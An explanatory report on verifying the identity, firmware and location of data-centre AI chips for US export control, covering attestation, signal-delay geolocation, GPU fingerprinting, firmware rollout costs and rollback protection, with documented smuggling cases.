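# Deploying verification software across fleets of AI chips: security and privacy

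## What it means to verify an AI chip from a distance

Remote verification of an AI chip means checking over a network what the chip is, what software it runs and, in some schemes, roughly where it is. An AI chip is a data-centre processor for training or running AI models, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Most of the chips these checks concern come from the US company Nvidia. Interest in the checks comes mainly from export control. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since had to find out whether chips sold to buyers elsewhere stay where those buyers said they would.

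Millions of AI chips are already in data centres. Their hardware can't be redesigned now, but verification software can still run on the servers that hold them or be added through an update to the chips' firmware. This makes software checks quick to deploy, but it also creates security and privacy risks. Someone might use a channel that updates thousands of machines to disable them, and regular reports of a machine's location and activity reveal a good deal about its owner's business to whoever receives them.

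### The layers of an AI server

A typical AI server holds eight GPUs alongside ordinary processors. Several layers of software lie between a chip and an outsider who wants to check it, and different parties control those layers. The operator is the company that runs the server.

| Layer | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Does the computing and holds a secret key | The chipmaker designs it; the operator has it in hand |
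| Firmware | Starts the chip and controls it beneath the operating system | The chipmaker writes and signs it; the operator installs updates |
| Driver | Passes work and queries between the operating system and the chip | The chipmaker publishes it; the operator picks the version |
| Operating system | Runs the server's programs | The operator, or a customer who rents the whole machine |
| Host agent | Reads the chips' state and reports it | The operator installs it and can remove it |
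| Remote service | Receives the reports and checks them | Usually the chipmaker or a cloud company |

The chipmaker controls the firmware through a digital signature. Before a chip runs new firmware, it checks that the chipmaker's private key signed the code, and it rejects anything else. Even a company that owns its chips therefore cannot normally run its own firmware on them. But the chipmaker has no physical control over the data centre. The operator decides when to install an update and whether the machine connects to the internet.

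The operator controls the software that runs above the firmware. It can go back to an older driver, delete the host agent or filter what the agent sends. Evidence from the chip has to pass through this software. Intel (2026) explains in its guide to GPU attestation that the GPU driver supplies the evidence and must run on the same server as the GPU. A remote check that simply trusted the host would therefore be of little use against an operator who wanted to hide something.

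### How attestation works

Attestation, a chip's signed statement of its identity and firmware state, is the standard solution to that problem. It lets an outsider trust the statement without trusting the machine that relays it.

The verifier, the party checking the chip, starts the exchange by generating a random number *n*, called a nonce, and sending it to the server. For Nvidia chips the nonce is 32 bytes long, so the same number will in practice never come up twice. This prevents an operator from reusing a good answer saved from an earlier exchange, because the old answer contains the old number.

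The chip then measures its firmware, which means computing the firmware's cryptographic hash, *m* = H(firmware). This hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the code changes. Tampered firmware could report a false hash, so the chip starts up from a small piece of fixed code, which measures the next piece before letting it run. That fixed code and the chip's secret key form the root of trust, on which all the chip's later signatures and checks depend.

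Next the chip uses its device key *k* to sign the nonce and the measurement together, giving *s* = Sign(*k*, *n*, *m*). The key stays inside the chip. The operator's software can deliver the signed message or drop it, but any alteration invalidates the signature.

Finally, the verifier confirms that the chipmaker issued the key and has not revoked it, that the signature is valid, and that the nonce in the reply is the one it sent. It also compares *m* with reference values that the chipmaker publishes for each version, which Intel calls "golden measurements". For Nvidia chips, a service run by Nvidia usually does this comparison. The sample result in Intel's guide lists each GPU's hardware model, unique device number, and firmware and driver versions, and shows whether each check passed.

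If every check passes, the verifier knows that a particular genuine chip, running known firmware, answered after the challenge was sent. It does not know where the chip is. Intel's sample has no location field, and a signed answer can travel over any network, so a reply from Kuala Lumpur looks the same as one from Shenzhen. Timing the reply can narrow down the location, since a chip that answers a server very quickly must be near it. The verifier also does not learn what the chip is doing, because the firmware has the same fingerprint whether the chip is training a military model or sitting idle. If no reply comes, the verifier cannot tell whether the chip is in a crate, is broken, or was disconnected by its operator.

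Chipmakers built GPU attestation for cloud customers, who want proof that nobody has tampered with a rented machine before they send it private data. The cloud company has every reason to help. Export control is a harder setting because the operator itself is under suspicion and has physical possession of the chip. Someone who extracted the device key could answer challenges without the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report from a workshop of hardware-security and policy researchers, therefore treats protection against physical tampering as essential, with attackers that may include states.

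### Smuggled chips and faked inspections

Estimates of how many chips have reached China illegally vary widely. The best current estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

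Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. First, it used indictments and press investigations to count chips that had allegedly left legitimate supply chains, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. Second, it multiplied the number of grey-market vendors in China by the volume each one sells. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. The agreement is reassuring, though both methods use a few of the same cases. The largest unknown is the share of diversion that is discovered, which Epoch AI puts anywhere between 10% and 80%.

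Customs records are also consistent with smuggling. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. None of these figures covers chips that stay in South-East Asia and serve Chinese customers over the internet. US rules generally permitted this arrangement in those years, and a location check would not flag it.

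The best-documented case concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a US manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the indictment alleges that a South-East Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers on the men's instructions. At least $510 million worth allegedly went on to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

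When the manufacturer's compliance staff and the Commerce Department came to inspect, prosecutors say, the group staged thousands of non-working replicas of servers that had already left for China. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), one defendant also posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

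Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang has not appeared in court, and Super Micro is not a defendant. On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei Shao, to the case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says the defendants diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and others.

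The case of Megaspeed shows that counting chips by hand can be inconclusive even when no forgery is alleged. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. When Nvidia audited it at the US government's request, about 50,000 were missing (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Nvidia later said that visits to further warehouses had located "substantially" all of the chips, but it didn't say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and outsiders have no independent way to settle the matter.

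Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long maintained that there was no evidence of diversion. Before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, he said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) also reports his explanation that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look inside some of the boxes during inspections. Huang denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he cited Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's own monitoring software, as a help against smuggling, but said that no company could stop it alone.

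One argument for remote checks is that they need less labour. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but too costly for routine use, given BIS's small budget and outdated technology. Inspectors also need a list of what should be in the building, and BIS's records show cumulative shipments, not current stock. Video inspection is cheaper but easier to fake. Only one of the ten methods they survey works through the chip itself. It checks location by combining attestation with the timing of replies. They rate it as highly effective and non-invasive, though it provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location checks on exported chips.

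Attestation would have only partly dealt with the dummy servers. A non-working replica has no key and cannot sign a reply, so an inspector who challenged the machines in the warehouse would have had immediate grounds for suspicion. But the real servers, by then allegedly in China, could have kept giving genuine answers to challenges sent over the internet. Simpler questions might have exposed the scheme earlier. The buyer was reportedly a Bangkok firm, and Grunewald points out that its servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in a country that has only a few hundred.

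### Reading, changing and stopping

Arguments over remote checks on AI chips often fail to distinguish between reading a chip, changing it and stopping it. Reading a chip means obtaining information about its state, such as its identity, firmware version or temperature. Changing it means replacing the software it runs. Stopping it means preventing it from computing, or slowing it until it is useless.

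A report-only mechanism reads information and passes it to someone who decides what to do. Avellar and Grunewald put all their methods in this class. They define verification as obtaining information that shows, with high confidence, whether someone has violated export controls, and they leave the response to investigators. An enforcing mechanism acts on the chip itself when a check fails. O'Gara and colleagues make a similar distinction between mechanisms that give governments visibility and mechanisms that enforce rules. Their main example of enforcement is offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence.

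These powers are currently split between the operator and the chipmaker. The operator can stop any chip by cutting its power, but it cannot write firmware. The chipmaker can write and sign firmware, but it usually needs the operator to install it. BIS can neither stop a chip nor write firmware, and it depends on what exporters and inspectors tell it.

The boundaries are less firm than the definitions suggest, especially the one between changing and stopping. Anyone who can get signed firmware onto a chip can include an instruction to stop it. An update that adds a remote off switch may arrive by the same route, and with an equally valid signature, as one that adds only a location report. An operator who cannot inspect the code has to trust the chipmaker about which one it has received. A host agent is less worrying in this respect because it leaves the firmware alone and the operator can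 delete it, but that also makes it a weak check on a dishonest operator, who could simply remove it.

Reading information from a chip can also lead someone to disable it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could let someone deactivate chips that turn up in export-controlled countries. Verification can also block a job unintentionally. Intel warns that if Nvidia's verification service is slow or unreachable, Intel's own service returns an error and no attestation result. The chip still works, but a customer whose software waits for that result before releasing its data cannot start the job.

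## Estimating a chip's location from signal delay

Attestation proves which chip answered a challenge but not where it is, so a verifier who wants the location must also time the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds cannot be more than a few hundred kilometres away. Researchers developed delay-based location checks largely to catch cloud companies that moved customers' data abroad in breach of contract. Brass and Aarne proposed them for AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Nvidia's location software also relies on delay, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

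Satellite positioning would be more precise, but it is poorly suited to data centres. GPS signals often fail to get through the walls, and the position a chip reports depends on whatever signals its receiver picks up, which may be forged. IAPS points out that researchers have forged GPS signals with about $200 of equipment.

### The distance limit

The check uses a landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random challenge and starts a clock. The host passes the challenge to the chip, the chip signs it with its device key, and the host sends the signed reply back. The landmark then stops the clock and checks the signature. Only the landmark's clock is used, so an operator can't affect the measurement by changing the time on its own machines. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, BIS would periodically ask exporters or end users to start the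 check with the nearest landmark.

The measured time covers the trip out, the signing and the trip back. It sets an upper limit on the distance *d* between chip and landmark:

*d* ≤ *v* × (*T* − *p*) / 2

Here *T* is the round-trip time, *p* is the time the chip and its host spend on processing, and *v* is the signal's speed. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond (ms), two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore allows a distance of at most 100 km.

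Suppose an operator declares that a chip is in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore, and a landmark in Singapore gets the chip's signed reply after 2 ms. Even if processing took no time, the chip must be within 200 km if the signal travelled by fibre, or 300 km if it travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 ms by fibre and at least about 17 ms by any means. The island of Hainan is only some 2,000 km away, so ruling out the whole of China would require a stricter cut-off of about 13 ms, which the Johor chip still easily meets.

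Processing time is harder to determine than distance. If the landmark subtracts 3 ms for processing but the chip needs only 2 ms, the calculated limit is 100 km too short, and a chip outside it could pass. Subtracting only the shortest time any chip could need avoids this error, but every millisecond of processing left in the measured delay widens the circle by 100 km. That hardly matters in Johor, but Gdańsk in Poland and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad are about 100 km apart, so a single millisecond of uncertainty could widen the circle by the whole distance between them.

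### Near, but never far

An operator can delay a reply by holding it back or sending it by a longer route, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, therefore describe round-trip time as "one-sided evidence". A reply after 2 ms shows that the chip is near Singapore. A reply after 30 ms would be expected from a chip in Shenzhen, but it could also come from one in Johor with a congested connection.

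The check lets an honest operator show that a chip is not in China, but it cannot find a smuggled chip. IAPS proposes a hard time limit for replies, beyond which the verifier treats a restricted location as possible. O'Gara and colleagues likewise suggest that regulators could assume the worst about slow replies. Under such a rule, a smuggler gains little by adding delay, because the chip is then listed for investigation. Chips whose honest operators have poor connections are also listed.

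IAPS worked through an example using real network measurements and a hypothetical landmark in Osaka. A signal from a chip in Tokyo took 4.665 ms to travel one way, which puts the chip within 933 km of the landmark by fibre and therefore outside China. From Shanghai, the signal took 24.24 ms. The chip could then be up to 4,848 km away, so the verifier could not rule out China.

However, the Tokyo result depends on the assumed signal speed. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the 933 km circle grows to about 1,400 km and includes Shanghai. A verifier who wants a limit that nobody can beat has to use this wider circle, and will then be unable to clear many chips that are where they are supposed to be. After some experiments with real network times, IAPS thought this might happen in more than half of cases. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem for this chip.

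Verifiers can tighten their estimates by calibration. Landmarks measure the delays between one another over known distances to estimate how far a signal usually travels over the internet in a given time. An unsigned implementation outline that shares its title with the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommends a curve that about 95% of the measured pairs fall below. The resulting limit is statistical rather than physical, so a chip could appear closer than it is if it uses a private line that carries signals faster than the ordinary internet.

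Advocates of location checks sometimes blur this distinction. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, argues that attackers can add delay but never reduce it. This holds for the limit set by the speed of light, but not for estimates calibrated to ordinary internet traffic, which give the more impressive accuracy figures.

### Detours and landmark networks

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS gives the example of a packet that went through Stockholm and Munich and travelled 11,050 km to get from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 km apart. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 ms, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far away. A delay that long can't rule out any place on Earth, because light in fibre can travel 20,000 km, roughly the greatest distance between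 any two places, and return in 200 ms.

Detours can cause false alarms, but they never make a distant chip look close. Placing landmarks near the chips' expected locations reduces these false alarms. Each landmark also takes many measurements and keeps the fastest, since temporary congestion can only slow a reply. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests about 20 pings. It also warns against data centres whose traffic runs through a cloud company's private network before reaching the public internet, because this adds delay unrelated to distance.

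With several landmarks, the verifier draws a circle around each one and keeps only the area where all the circles overlap. None of the landmarks has to be in China. IAPS estimated that several dozen landmarks at most would cover the world if the goal is only to rule out restricted countries. The Americas, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would need only a few each because they are far from the restricted countries, while parts of East Asia might need one for every large city.

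Estimates for a more accurate network are higher. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) estimates that good accuracy worldwide would require fewer than 500 servers. IAPS later estimated 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, the same range Avellar and Grunewald give for the network. The sum is trivial for a company with Nvidia's revenue, and even BIS, for which the administration requested $450 million in 2027, could probably afford it.

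The location estimate can be wrong if landmarks report false measurements. IAPS cites an experiment in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift an estimate by about 700 km. Sheng and colleagues designed *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) to withstand this kind of attack by combining distances in a way that still works when some landmarks report false measurements. Landmarks inside or close to a hostile country would give the tightest circles, but they would also be the easiest for that country to seize or break into.

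Bill Foster, a US congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, prefers a landmark inside the data centre. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* he describes a "trusted electronic sentinel module" that sends challenges to the GPUs around it, which sign them and reply. Over a few metres, signals don't take detours and replies can be very fast. But the location estimate then depends on knowing where the module is, so somebody has to install it and make sure that nobody moves it along with the chips.

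### Measured accuracy

There is little public evidence from H100 chips. Several sources mention a successful demonstration, which Avellar and Grunewald call "rudimentary", but none gives a measured error. The only design detail comes from Transformer, which reports that the landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, a service for running small programs in Google's data centres. This suggests that a verifier could rent landmarks instead of building them. An advocacy page, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, claims accuracy of about 50 miles (80 km) for this type of check and points to working H100 prototypes, but it describes no test that produced the figure.

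Measurements on other AI chips are more informative. Alpay and Alpay rented GPUs from cloud companies and tried to confirm their advertised locations. In two of the tests, they used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices with recorded positions. They also checked whether the same measurements would rule out a set of false locations.

| Machine | Landmarks that gave usable times | Tightest circle (radius) | Distance from declared site | False locations |
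|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km | Rejected all 11 |
| Nvidia V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km | Rejected all 11 |
| Rented machine in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | No close estimate | Rejected nine, accepted Reykjavik |

The differences come mainly from how close the nearest landmark was. The B200 had one that measured a round trip of 0.79 ms. In the Sofia test, the tightest circle was so large that Iceland remained possible, and Alpay and Alpay needed other network records to exclude it, although the measurements had already excluded Singapore, Tokyo and Mumbai. The B200 test also showed that a landmark can be bad without an attacker. Alpay and Alpay discarded one of the original 169 devices because it reported a reply in under a millisecond, which was impossible from its registered position. That position was presumably wrong.

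These results show how well the network part of the check works when the operator isn't cheating. The B200's server did not answer pings, so the devices timed a connection to an open port on it. They did not time a signature from the GPU. A real check would also include the signing and the host's handling of the reply, and each millisecond of uncertainty in those steps would add more distance than the circle's 79 km.

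Studies of ordinary internet hosts suggest similar accuracy. The service in *BFT-PoLoc* located hosts to within 100 km across a large fraction of the area it covered, mainly in the United States. Kohls and Diaz achieved about the same precision in Europe in 2022, using 80 landmarks. Both regions have dense, well-connected networks. O'Gara and colleagues list accuracy around the export-controlled countries, where it matters most, as an open question. For sites close to a border, they suggest adding authenticated satellite signals, which are harder to forge than ordinary GPS signals but would need an antenna at the data centre.

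### Chips that do not answer

The check provides no information about a chip between export and installation, when smugglers often move chips. Some of the servers in the Super Micro case may never have run in the country of sale. If so, a landmark would have had no replies from them to check.

A chip's failure to reply is informative only if someone knows which chips should be replying. IAPS recommends a central registry that lists each chip's owner and expected location, as do Avellar and Grunewald. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* adds that owners should have to report when they resell a chip or take it out of service. An investigator could then ask, for example, why 2,000 servers delivered in April had still not replied in June. IAPS also suggests watching for chips that have stopped replying and for sudden changes in a chip's usual delay. Either could mean that the chip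 has moved, though a new network contract or a failed power supply would look much the same.

Many legitimate chips also fail to respond. Data-centre firewalls normally block unexpected messages from outside, so operators would have to let the landmarks' messages through. Some secure sites have no internet connection at all, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open how the protocol could work there. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the Chip Security Act would accept on-site audits or certification for such places. That answers the legal objection, but audits and certification require the labour that remote checks are supposed to save.

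A single bad result should not trigger an accusation. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the bad results persist. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for a fleet of AI chips. In a fleet of a million, even one false alarm per thousand chips would give BIS a thousand cases to investigate.

### Copied keys and physical fingerprints

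Reply timing helps locate a chip only if that chip sent the reply. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who could read the chip's device key could load it onto a second chip in a permitted place. The second chip would then reply quickly and with a valid signature while the original worked elsewhere. Adding landmarks would not help, because they would all locate the second chip.

Nvidia fuses the key into the GPU during manufacture and says it never exposes the key to software, firmware or the host. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that the key is very small and difficult to remove. Extracting it would take specialised laboratory tools, so most smugglers could not do it, but a state might. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that Nvidia did not design this protection to resist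 advanced attacks by someone who physically possesses the chip.

Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip instead by the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between GPUs of the same model. A program can detect some of these differences through timing. In their program, the GPU's many processing units all try to increase a shared counter at the same time, and each unit records the value it reads. The order in which the units reach the counter differs from one GPU to another. The verifier sends a random number, the seed, which controls which threads take part and how long each one waits. Every seed therefore gives a different fingerprint, so a recorded answer can't be reused in a later check.

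Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each chip, for a total of 480 runs. For each chip and seed, they stored eight runs as a reference and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They matched a single run to the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval: 97.3% to 99.5%). Taking the better match of two runs raised the figure to 100% (98.5% to 100%).

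These are good results for a first attempt, but 24 chips is a very small sample compared with a fleet of thousands. Tee and Happel also had no data on whether a fingerprint survives transport, a restart or a change of temperature, and they say the method would need adversarial testing before anyone relied on it. Registration could also be a burden, because each seed works for only one check. A weekly check over five years would use 260 seeds, and recording them with eight reference runs each, as in the experiment, would occupy every chip for about an hour and three-quarters before sale.

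The fingerprint's running time is a more serious obstacle. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, but in the Singapore example, only about 15 ms separate a normal reply from Johor and the earliest possible reply from Shenzhen. That gap is roughly half a percent of the running time. If the running time varied by more than this, or if an operator made the program slightly faster, a chip in Shenzhen could return its own genuine fingerprint and still appear to be in Johor.

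Other researchers have found fingerprints in the delay between a GPU's processing units and its shared cache, a fast memory on the chip. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, measured this delay for all 142 units on each of two Nvidia L40s. The average was almost identical, 277.5 clock cycles on one chip and 277.8 on the other, but the pattern across the units was clearly different, and a classifier distinguished the two chips every time. The pattern stayed the same after an hour at full load. Because the experiment covered only two chips, it doesn't show that each chip's pattern is unique.

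Alpay and Alpay combine a cache fingerprint of this sort with their location measurements and argue that it closes the gap left by relays, because a machine standing in for the chip would have the wrong pattern. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they measured the fingerprint and the network delay separately and joined the results in one certificate. The timing therefore doesn't show where the GPU was when it produced the fingerprint. They also designed the method for customers who rent a GPU and run the test program themselves. In export control, the suspected operator would run the program and could record the fixed pattern and send it again.

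Some fingerprints identify a GPU's model but not the individual chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses tiny rounding differences in arithmetic, which are the same for every GPU of a given model. They could reveal that an older chip is being passed off as an H100, but not that one H100 has been swapped for another.

For now, a fingerprint could not replace the device key in a timed check over the internet. It would be more useful during an inspection, where the inspector can see the machine and a three-second delay doesn't matter. A chip with a copied key would give a valid signature, but its fingerprint would not match the one on record.

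## Adding a check to installed chips through a firmware update

A landmark can time a chip only if something on the server accepts the landmark's challenge and gets the chip to sign it. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chipmakers add this function to chips already in use through a firmware update. The main attraction is that an update would cost far less than replacing the chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), whereas Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million.

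Estimates of the time needed are also low. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of as little as six months. AI Frontiers argues that the hardware doesn't have to change, because the chips already contain what they need to communicate with landmarks. If that is right, it answers sceptics who say that major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) considered a more demanding update, one that stops a chip without a valid licence, and estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. These are outsiders' estimates, and Petrie admits that the necessary details of the chips are not public.

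*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that adding a check through a firmware update would probably need substantial help from the chip's designer, because chip designs are proprietary and only the manufacturer can sign firmware.

A location check may not need new firmware. The H100 already signs random numbers for attestation, so a host agent could pass a landmark's challenge to the existing signing function. IAPS describes its own scheme as "pure-software". Building the check into firmware would make it harder for an operator to remove, and might make the chip's processing time more predictable, which would tighten the distance limit. But every server would need an update that is much more disruptive than installing a program.

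### From source code to a running chip

The chipmaker first writes the code. Avellar and Grunewald's version needs a unique secret key for each chip, secure storage for that key, and a limited interface through which the chip and landmarks exchange challenges and replies. H100s already have a key that the update could use, so new keys would not have to be delivered through machines that belong to the suspected operator. Petrie recommends that outside auditors review the code and try to break it, because chipmakers have an incentive to keep costs low and avoid disturbing customers.

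The chipmaker then signs the firmware and publishes its hash as a reference value for attestation. If an operator installs the update before the new value is available to the verifier, the verifier will reject a chip running legitimate firmware. The old value also has to remain valid until the rollout ends, or every server still waiting for the update would fail attestation.

Nvidia already releases firmware updates regularly. Its *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide*, which covers Nvidia's own DGX servers, listed ten releases by July 2026. The operator gets the package from a customer support site, according to Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates*; Nvidia does not send it directly to the machines. Installing the package requires the network address, username and password of the server's baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets the operator manage the server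 remotely.

The operator has to stop all work on the GPUs before installing the update. Nvidia's *Firmware Update Steps* warns that even the standard command for checking a GPU's status can block the update, and that a heavy load can leave an "unusable component". Operators also should not start monitoring services during the update. A verifier therefore needs advance notice of maintenance, or it may wrongly conclude that the chips have moved when they stop responding.

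The operator updates the BMC and restarts it, then updates the motherboard tray and finally the GPU tray, which holds the eight GPUs. Updating the two trays takes about 90 minutes in total, and the network adapters take another 30. A reset over the network activates most of the new firmware, but some components, including the separate security chips that check firmware before it runs, have to lose power completely to activate theirs. Someone must unplug every power supply for five to six minutes, unless the data centre can cut the power remotely.

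A small change is no easier to make on newer servers. Operators of Nvidia's DGX B200 cannot update the GPU firmware alone and must update the entire GPU tray (Nvidia, 2025, *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide*). Adding a few lines of code for a location check would therefore also mean installing firmware for the switches and other components, and any of those installations could fail.

After the restart, the operator lists the installed versions to confirm that the update worked. An outside verifier cannot trust this list, so it requests a fresh attestation instead.

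When an update fails, the operator can often just try again. Servers with the oldest firmware need the most work. An H100 server on either of the first two releases cannot go straight to version 24.09.1 without a factory reset afterwards, so the operator has to install an intermediate version first. Some early B200 firmware also needs an intermediate step, because its data structures are incompatible with those of later versions.

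### The cost of updating 100,000 GPUs

Suppose a company updates the firmware on 100,000 GPUs, and the update takes each GPU offline for half an hour and permanently disables 0.1% of them. The company would lose 50,000 GPU-hours to downtime, worth $100,000 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. Replacing the 100 disabled GPUs would cost $3 million at $30,000 each.

Half an hour is optimistic. With Nvidia's figure of 90 minutes for the two trays, the fleet loses 150,000 GPU-hours, worth $300,000. This is still only about 0.02% of the fleet's annual computing time.

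The failure rate is illustrative, but it can be compared with the rate of ordinary breakdowns. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them each year. At that rate, the company would replace 450 GPUs a year even without the update. The update would add about as many failures as twelve weeks of ordinary breakdowns, perhaps within a few days.

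The estimate of under $1 million excludes these costs, which fall on operators. If the same failure rate held across 4 million H100s, the update would destroy 4,000 of them, worth $120 million. Replacing all 4 million would cost a thousand times as much, so the retrofit would still be far cheaper.

Large training jobs can greatly increase the GPU time lost to an update. If a job runs on 16,000 GPUs and stops whenever some of its servers go offline, updating 1,000 GPUs at a time stops the whole job 16 times, for 90 minutes each time, and loses 384,000 GPU-hours. Updating all 16,000 between two jobs loses only 24,000. An operator could avoid most of the loss by updating spare servers and swapping them into the job. Without enough spares, updating all the servers together loses the least GPU time but is also the riskiest option, because a serious fault would affect every server at once.

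### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, the operator updates a small share of the servers, waits, and continues only if they stay healthy. This lets the operator stop early if the update turns out to be worse than expected. It does not change the underlying failure rate, so if 0.1% of GPUs fail at every stage, the company still loses 100 of them by the end.

The table shows how many GPUs the company would have lost by the end of each stage, both at the expected failure rate of 0.1% and if a serious fault disables 5% of them.

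| Share of fleet updated | Servers | GPUs | Disabled at 0.1% | Disabled at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 125 | 1,000 | 1 | 50 |
| 10% | 1,250 | 10,000 | 10 | 500 |
| 50% | 6,250 | 50,000 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 100% | 12,500 | 100,000 | 100 | 5,000 |

An operator who stops after the first stage loses about 50 GPUs to the serious fault instead of 5,000. The fault would be hard to miss. If it disables whole servers, and each server independently has a 5% chance of failing, the probability that all 125 survive is 0.95¹²⁵, or about 0.2%.

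Rare faults are much harder to catch. If only one server in a thousand fails, there is an 88% chance that no server in the first stage will fail. The operator would have to update about 3,000 servers, almost a quarter of the fleet, to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

A mixed fleet also weakens the test. Suppose the first 125 servers are split equally among five combinations of GPU and server model. A fault that disables 5% of the servers in one combination has a 28% chance of disabling none of the 25 in the first stage. The operator needs either a larger first stage or a separate rollout for each combination.

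Some faults appear only after days of use, so the operator also has to wait between stages. Waiting a week after each of the first three stages adds three weeks, which is acceptable for a location check but long for firmware that fixes a vulnerability attackers are already exploiting. Skipping the stages can be worse, as the security company CrowdStrike found when a faulty update crashed millions of Windows machines in July 2024.

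Nvidia's software already lets an operator work this way. The *DGX GB200 Firmware Update Guide* (Nvidia, 2025) describes a trial run that lists which components an update would change without changing them. The operator can then update selected servers by name and check the results for a whole rack. No single party controls the pace across companies, because each operator decides when to install. Nvidia could offer the firmware to a few customers first, but a legal deadline for everyone would leave less time for this.

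### Preventing a return to old firmware

A signature proves that the chipmaker approved the firmware, but not that the firmware is recent. An operator who wants to avoid the location check could reinstall an older version that lacks it but still has a valid signature. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number, *v*<sub>min</sub>, in the device. The chip starts firmware of version *v* only if the signature is valid and *v* ≥ *v*<sub>min</sub>, and the minimum can only increase.

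Suppose firmware version 12 introduces the location check and the minimum version the chip will run is 9. The operator can install version 12, pass an inspection and then return to version 11. Raising the minimum to 12 prevents this, because version 11 will no longer start. Petrie therefore wants owners to raise the minimum when they first install the new firmware. He also wants the attestation report to include the minimum, so that a verifier can confirm the change.

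Engineers have several ways to make the minimum version number hard to reset. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on security modules in cars, lists fuses that a device can blow but not restore, and version counters in tamper-resistant memory. The signature should also cover the version number, so that nobody can relabel old firmware as new.

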